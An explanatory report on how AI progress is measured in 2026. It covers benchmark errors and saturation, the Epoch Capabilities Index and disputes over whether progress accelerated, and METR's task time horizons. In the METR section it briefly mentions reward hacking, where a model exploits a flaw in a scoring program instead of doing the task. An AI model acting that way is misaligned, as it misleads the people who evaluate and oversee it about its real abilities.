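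There is good evidence that developers usually exaggerate their models' scores only slightly, at least on one test. Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond scores that developers published for eight models with its own results. The published score was higher for six models and lower for two, and the average difference was 0.7 points. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant. A comparison this noisy could easily miss an exaggeration of 2 points, but not one large enough to explain much of the rise in scores from about 39% to 96%.

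FrontierMath raises a different worry because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. OpenAI's scores on this test therefore deserve less weight than other companies' scores. But OpenAI's access doesn't explain why Fable 5.1, from a competitor without that access, scores 87.8% on the hardest tier in OpenAI's current table.

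### Faulty questions

Errors in a test can push scores in either direction. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly still gets less than full marks. Grading that is too lenient gives points for poor answers, so even the weakest models score higher than they should.

False ceilings seem to be more common. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could probably score little more than 84% without cheating. Scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which may have looked like a slowdown in coding ability when there was little room left to improve.

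OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task would score only about 70% on those alone, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Many of those points may come from lenient tests, since human reviewers found tests that accept incomplete work in 9.4% of the tasks.

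By the same figures, the faults can explain only part of the rise. Even if all of the early models' 23.3% came from sound tasks and the latest model passed every broken one, the latest model would still have solved sound tasks worth about 50% of the benchmark. Those are the least favourable assumptions, so the real gain was at least 27 points in eight months.

Mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems, but many still contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set. According to Digital Applied (2026), models then scored higher across the board but kept roughly the same ranking, which suggests that right answers had often been marked wrong on the old version. Similarly, eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average when researchers checked and corrected Humanity's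 Last Exam. Such errors make models look worse than they are, and they exaggerate progress only when someone compares an old score on the faulty version with a new score on the corrected one.

Most benchmarks have never had such an audit. Epoch AI has begun to review other organisations' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a batch of results in *The Epoch Brief* in October. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four could not be judged because too little information about them had been published.

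### Why the famous tests are the ones that fall

People who write benchmarks look for questions that current models get wrong, because a test that models already pass is of little use. Scores at launch are therefore low by design. The questions also tend to be verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. Once a test becomes well known, developers have a commercial reason to train for the skills it covers, even if they never train on the questions themselves. This process should produce scores that start low and then rise steeply, and it would do so on some benchmarks even if progress elsewhere were slow.

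Publicity also skews which results readers see. OpenAI's announcement of Astra opens with its scores of 98% on FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Tables further down include much smaller gains over Sol. Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench against Sol's 59.9%, 49.3% on a medicinal chemistry test against 47.4%, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro against 32.3%. These gains range from 0.4 to 4.8 points, compared with 55 points on ARC-AGI-3. Faulty questions might be holding some of those scores down, but someone who read only the opening paragraph would not know that the gains were so uneven.

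Some recent tests remain very hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. That is impressive because human mathematicians have failed to settle them, but the test is far from saturated.

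*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that the best of 13 models closed 29.7% of the gap between a working starting point and a perfect score on the benchmark's 45 AI research tasks. A perfect score can mean zero error, which may be impossible, so nobody knows how close to 100% a model could get. The low score shows that the benchmark is hard, but it is only a few days old, and we need results from later models to tell whether progress on it is slow.

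### A board game that models could not learn

In July 2026 Epoch AI published EBR-bench, a test that seemed to expose a lasting weakness in AI models. Models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based board game. They can take notes between games, and only the last few games count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games. They stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced player had achieved.

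How the models played suggests why. In this game, the day ends when a player's deck runs out, and damage removes cards from the deck. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds. They also tried few of the possible decks, although they could use 80% of their games to experiment. A guide with an experienced player's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more explicit guide later helped more.

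Newer models overturned this result within months. In September, Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*. The best of the human players Epoch AI had recruited over the summer used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the test was meant to measure. Frontier models now perform above the median human on average, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

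A high score doesn't show that a model learned anything, since the model might have played well from the first game. Epoch AI therefore compares runs of ten games with runs of two, scoring each run by the better of its last two games. At the time of an outside audit in July, the longer runs scored about the same or worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten games.

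The comparison with people is rough. Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a player's first two games and last two, but players knew that the first games didn't count, so some may have held back in those. Only 13 people finished. The test also covered only one game, and the auditors thought the set-up gave models too little help to show how well they could learn. Still, a forecast based on the July result, the strongest evidence available on learning from practice, would have been wrong by the end of the year.

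The best models also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, going from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within six months. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that they win up to 20% of games at the hardest setting, so the game still has some use as a test.

### What a harder test costs

Replacing a saturated benchmark used to mean writing harder questions. Now that models can do tasks that take people a day or more, it often means paying experts to spend days on each task to provide a human result for comparison. Suppose a new test has 50 tasks of 32 hours each, and two experts try every task. That takes 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert time, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or of failed attempts. At $50 an hour, the minimum that METR pays programmers according to Lee, the experts' time would cost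 $160,000. With specialists' fees, it could easily cost more than $1 million.

Recruiting people and finding time may be bigger obstacles than money. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, since they would have to leave their jobs. Benchmarks also take months to write and check, and one that takes six months to build could be nearly saturated by the time it is released.

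Running the tests has become expensive too. One run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold cost about $26,000 at the highest effort setting. Epoch AI has halved the number of runs in its larger EBR-bench experiments to pay for a wider range of experiments, which makes each result less certain. If testers can't keep up with AI progress, models will score near the maximum on more of the benchmarks in use.

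A test of unsolved problems such as *FrontierMath Erdős* needs no human baseline or secret answer key, because a computer can check any proof a model submits. But each problem can test for discovery only once, because later models may have read the published solution.

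## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Because benchmarks saturate within a few years, no single one can show progress over a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead estimates one score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, of which Epoch AI lists 41. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, these include old, saturated tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, which let the index cover earlier models.

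### How the index joins different tests

The method comes from item response theory, which designers of modern IQ tests also use. A plain percentage treats 60% on an easy exam and 60% on a hard one as the same result. Item response theory estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, looking for the values that best explain all the results. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, apply this to whole benchmarks. With each benchmark's slope included, their formula for a model's expected score is

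1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A has an ability of 1 and scores 73% on the easy test, so that test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 12% on the hard test. The formula gives 12% when ability is two units below difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its ability is 3. We can predict that model B would score 95% on the easy test.

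Model A makes this possible because it took both tests. One such model isn't enough in practice, because the slopes are unknown too. If the hard test had a slope of 2, model A's 12% would put it only one unit below the test's difficulty. The test's difficulty and model B's ability would then both be 2, halving model B's lead over model A. A third model with an ability of 2 could show which slope is right, because it should score 27% on the hard test if the slope is 1 and 50% if the slope is 2.

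Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four results. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the team fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force newer models to score higher.

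Epoch AI later rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 points. A 20-point gain would take a model from 50% to about 70% on a test like WinoGrande, where scores rise slowly with capability, and from 50% to 97% on a test where they rise four times as steeply.

The method uses each benchmark's average score instead of the results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well.

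### The trend since 2022

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. When they let the line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

Noise can produce a bend like this. The researchers ran their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The bend in the real data also fell just short of their threshold, which required progress to at least double in speed. It sped up by a factor of 1.95.

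Epoch AI then repeated the analysis with models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set records. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, again with a break in April 2024. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Still, a line with a break scored better than a straight one on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random, it did so in 80% to 90% of trials, depending on the criterion.

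The date of the break is a little odd because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, just after that interval ended. This may be because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose faster, two connected lines could only approximate the jump by bending early.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the record scores of non-reasoning and reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. The non-reasoning record rose by 6 points a year and the reasoning record by 14. The reasoning line also started about 5 points higher, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two groups are partly divided by date, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

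Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, on 9 November 2026. For that date, the September trend line gave about 168, and 174 is at the top of its 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, note that the score is above the trend but "just one data point".

Some of the excess may come from the index itself. Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so a model's score can change when results for other models come in. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Jaeho Lee first broke down its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and its score had risen to 169 by November. Claude Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166 by Mantell and Stewart's October update. If the top of the scale has drifted up by two or three points since Epoch AI fitted the trend, Fable 5.2 is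 only three or four points above the trend.

Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November, as Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains. The new version gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, for example 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a new weakness. In the formula, a model needs infinite ability to have an expected score of exactly 100%, so someone has to decide how to treat full marks, and the best models now get full marks more often. (Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with many benchmarks of its own. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a short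 online profile of the organisation.)

### Eight ways to draw the curve

Two straight lines are one of several ways to describe an acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. The slowest curve was a single straight line. The others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

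A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had left out. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until no models were left. The main comparison used the errors over the six months after each cut-off. To test how much the result depended on particular data, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with small parts of the data removed. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials.

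Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Three record scores, set about 18 months apart, show why this is so hard. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. All four curves in the table pass exactly through these scores.

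| Curve | August 2025 | November 2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 150 | 169 | 180 |
| Quadratic | 149 | 172 | 192 |
| Exponential | 148 | 175 | 204 |
| Hyperbola | 148 | 179 | 234 |
| Actual record | 150 (GPT-5) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | – |

In August 2025, which falls between two of the known scores, the curves are about 2 points apart, less than the uncertainty range of most individual scores. By August 2027 they are more than 50 points apart, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in November 2028.

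All the curves show scores rising faster after September 2024 than before, so the choice among them hardly affects a description of the past, but it greatly affects a forecast. Fable 5.2 falls between the quadratic and the exponential, but a drift of two or three points in the index would bring it much closer to the straight line.

Epoch AI's six-month test can't show which curve is right either, because the straight line and the exponential are still less than 5 points apart six months after the last of the three scores. Forecasting several years ahead requires a judgment about what is causing the progress and whether it will last. For instance, a second straight line makes sense if reasoning models were a one-off change. A hyperbola would require something like AI systems that keep speeding up their own development.

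### Where the acceleration did not appear

Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. Another possible explanation is that the WeirdML data start only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of pace.

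The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, verifiable tasks that developers have deliberately worked on. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Results on the Maryland law exams are consistent with this warning, since GPT-5.5 did no better on them in 2026 than o3 did a year earlier, although GPT-5.5 scores about 12 points higher on the ECI.

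The choice of subjects can change which model comes first. Jaeho Lee reports that Astra led the overall index in September and also led on mathematics benchmarks alone, with 170. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra, 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

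### Is a point always worth the same?

All these rates of progress depend on the assumption that a point on the index always represents the same amount of ability. Epoch AI's guide to the index says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but that other things we care about need not rise in step with the index. For instance, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

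Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals. Temperature does, since going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But if one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, though it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis thinks claims about how fast AI is improving usually make this kind of mistake.

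The ECI has the same problem, despite its more sophisticated formula. Its intervals come from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed, on which a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that a simpler curve, with a straight middle section and sharp corners, fits the data just as well. Switching curves would not change the overall picture much, though, and Lewis considers this a relatively minor issue. Models' ECI scores and their ranks among all models correlate at about 0.97.

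A more serious difficulty is that we can relabel the scale without changing the order of the models. If we subtract 116.7 from each of the three scores used above (126.2, 136.6 and 158.6) and take the natural logarithm, we get 2.25, 2.99 and 3.73. The two steps are now equal, so the scores no longer show acceleration.

Lewis argues that nobody has shown that the curves relating ability to benchmark scores all have the same shape. If they did, a defender of the index could object that this relabelling would give different benchmarks curves of different shapes, which would seem like a good reason to prefer the original scale. Without that assumption, the results can establish only the order of the models, and the size of the gaps between them is a matter of convention. Lewis seems right, so more data of the same kind won't settle whether progress "really" accelerated.

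### Did the tests change in 2024?

Lewis also offers an explanation for the apparent acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. If the index increasingly measured those skills, scores would rise faster with the newer models even if their broader ability grew at the old rate.

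As evidence, Lewis compared the slopes of older and newer benchmarks. Those released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep on average, so the same improvement in ability raises scores more. WeirdML has a relatively shallow slope and shows no acceleration, which fits the explanation. METR's measure also combines a set of short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis suspects that combining them produced a similar bend. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks.

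However, steeper tests alone should not distort the index, because the formula corrects for steepness. In the example with models A and B, this correction halved model B's lead when the slope of the hard test doubled. The explanation works only if the fit underestimates the new slopes or the new tests measure a different mix of skills. The second possibility is quite plausible, but slopes are only indirect evidence for it.

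Lewis admits the case is far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress had really sped up and the index had measured it correctly. One way to check would be to build separate versions of the index from older and newer benchmarks. Lewis did not try this, partly because a bend might disappear just from having less data.

### Claims that don't depend on the scale

Rankings do not depend on the index having equal intervals. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-5 on any scale that keeps the models in order, although rankings of close rivals can still change with the choice of benchmarks, as they do for Astra and Fable 5.1. The date on which a model first passes a threshold does not depend on equal intervals either, nor do lags measured in months. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October scored about the same on cybersecurity as the leading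 closed models had six or seven months earlier.

A complete halt in progress would also show on any scale, because new models would stop setting records. There was no sign of this by November 2026.

Claims about the size of an improvement are harder to defend. On Ho and colleagues' index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is possibly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users found the earlier one more impressive. Lewis would say that the index can't prove those users wrong. Similarly, the statement that progress doubled in speed in 2024 accurately describes ECI scores, but it doesn't follow that ability itself grew twice as fast.

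Forecasters can avoid some of this by predicting when a specific result will occur, such as a model first scoring 80% on a particular benchmark. They still have to choose which scale to draw a straight line on. A line through the three ECI scores after the logarithmic relabelling gives exactly the exponential forecast in the table, a score of 204 in August 2027. Extending the more recent of the two straight lines on the ordinary scale gives 180 for the same month.

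## The length of tasks AI can complete

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score because it is measured in human working time. METR, the nonprofit that measures these horizons, mostly reports the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. On METR's chart, the horizons of frontier models rose from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in 2026.

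### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

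To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled contractors to do it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those.

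Each model then attempts each task six times, working inside a scaffold. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. It then fits this curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Ho and colleagues used the same S-shaped curve for the ECI, but with difficulty instead of the logarithm of human time.

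When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has these chances:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
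| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Success declines gradually. The same model would fail about one ten-minute task in six and still complete one eight-hour task in seven.

Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the growth isn't built into the method.

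### What a time horizon is not

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can keep working. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might need only an hour or two for an eight-hour task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

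A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would have helped with only some of its failures.

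The horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs AI can do, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any employee's daily work. METR compares its contractors to new hires, who know little about the project, while an experienced employee has years of context. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

Horizons also differ between fields. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

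### Doubling times since 2019

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. They also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

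METR revised its estimates in January 2026, when it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models, so this figure combined old and new estimates. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

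Much of that change came from the new tasks. On the new suite, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so between these two models the horizon doubled on average every 6.2 months on the old suite and every 4.9 months on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but the estimated doubling time still depends on which tasks are used.

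By then, the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed, and METR needs enough of those to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate.

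In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

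The table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent trend | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

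The November figure, about 110 days, is shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 but longer than January's estimate for models since 2024, so it isn't clear evidence that growth sped up during 2026. It does suggest that the fast growth of the previous two years continued on longer tasks.

The slowest and fastest plausible rates lead to very different horizons within two years. If the frontier horizon is now 40 hours, a seven-month doubling time would bring it to about 130 hours in a year and 430 hours in two, which is about two and a half months of full-time work. A 3.6-month doubling time would bring it to about 400 hours in a year and 4,000 hours in two, which is roughly two years of full-time work.

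### Tasks that need judgement

METR's software tasks suit reinforcement learning because they are verifiable, so progress on them may not carry over to work such as choosing a research direction. In November, METR therefore also tested models on tasks that need judgement and matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

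These results look bad next to a working week of software engineering, but they don't show that models have stopped improving at such work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is a little hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than METR would want for its own work, but it is still an improvement on the year before.

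How fast it improved is much harder to estimate, because two verbal ratings give no doubling time and each depends on what a few experts consider good work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. METR (2026) used two other open-ended tests in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. In Sunlight, an agent researches an open question and writes a report. *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* is a benchmark of conceptual reasoning.

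The November report also includes an appendix on modelling the MCI, METR's own combined index. An index can compare models without expressing their ability in human hours, which is useful as tasks get longer. But points on an index are harder to interpret than hours, as Nguyen and Fithian note of the ECI.

### Are the tasks too clean?

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need little background knowledge and are scored automatically, so they are weak evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply this conclusion. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel, limits the resources available, or takes place in a changing environment. The average task has 3.2 of these and none has more than eight, according to *Efficiency vs Capability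 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Kwa and colleagues found that AI models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The main reply is that this affects the level of the trend more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at similar rates on cleaner and messier tasks. If AI's horizons on real work are always a tenth as long as on test tasks, they will still double just as often. Reaching any given horizon on real work would then take another 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the November rate and just under two years at the original one.

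This reply is sound but limited, because even the messier group of tasks was fairly clean. Twelve of the sixteen kinds of messiness appear in none of the suite's tasks, so the results can't show how models are improving at work that involves them. Kwa and colleagues concede that their experiments could detect only large differences in trend, and that progress may be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that newer company data on the tasks staff delegate to AI suggest much shorter horizons than the chart does.

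Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small number of real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates on these problems fitted their measured horizons if task length was based on the contractors' times. By the same ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours could take someone who knows the code two to eight hours. A model should therefore save an employer with experienced staff far less time than its horizon suggests.

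The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to AI success outside software. METR found only a weak link between the two when it tried the method on video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a time horizon in such a field, but it is little help in predicting which tasks a model can do.

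### How long do the tasks take people?

The time measurements contain errors in both directions. METR thinks its times are probably too long for real experts, because the contractors had less context than someone doing similar work in a regular job. But its pay scheme shortens the times, because contractors earn bonuses on top of their hourly rate for succeeding and for finishing a task faster than everyone else who tries it.

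In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in human task times matter. METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although it may come from only a few people or an educated guess. Including this uncertainty throughout the calculation widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. If every human time were wrong by as much as people typically differ, horizons would be longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

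METR also leaves people's failed attempts out of its average task times, although someone who gives up after ten hours has provided some evidence that the task is long. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the November rate, which is a minor error when the question is whether progress will continue.

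An error that differs between short and long tasks is more serious than one that affects all tasks equally, because it changes the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues may have seen this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and got an even shorter doubling time. They suspected that the people who estimated the task lengths had underestimated how long the easy tasks in particular take.

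METR's own long tasks could have a similar problem. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. An increase from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 40 hours for Astra in September 2026 is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, Astra's real horizon would be 20 hours and the doubling time would be 4.4 months, still much shorter than the original seven months.

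The bias could also be in the opposite direction if METR assigned stronger contractors to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. An average contractor would then take longer on the long tasks than the recorded times, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release data on which contractors did which tasks, which would help settle the question.

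### Is every doubling the same step?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on results from 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, that could rise or stay level but not fall.

The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

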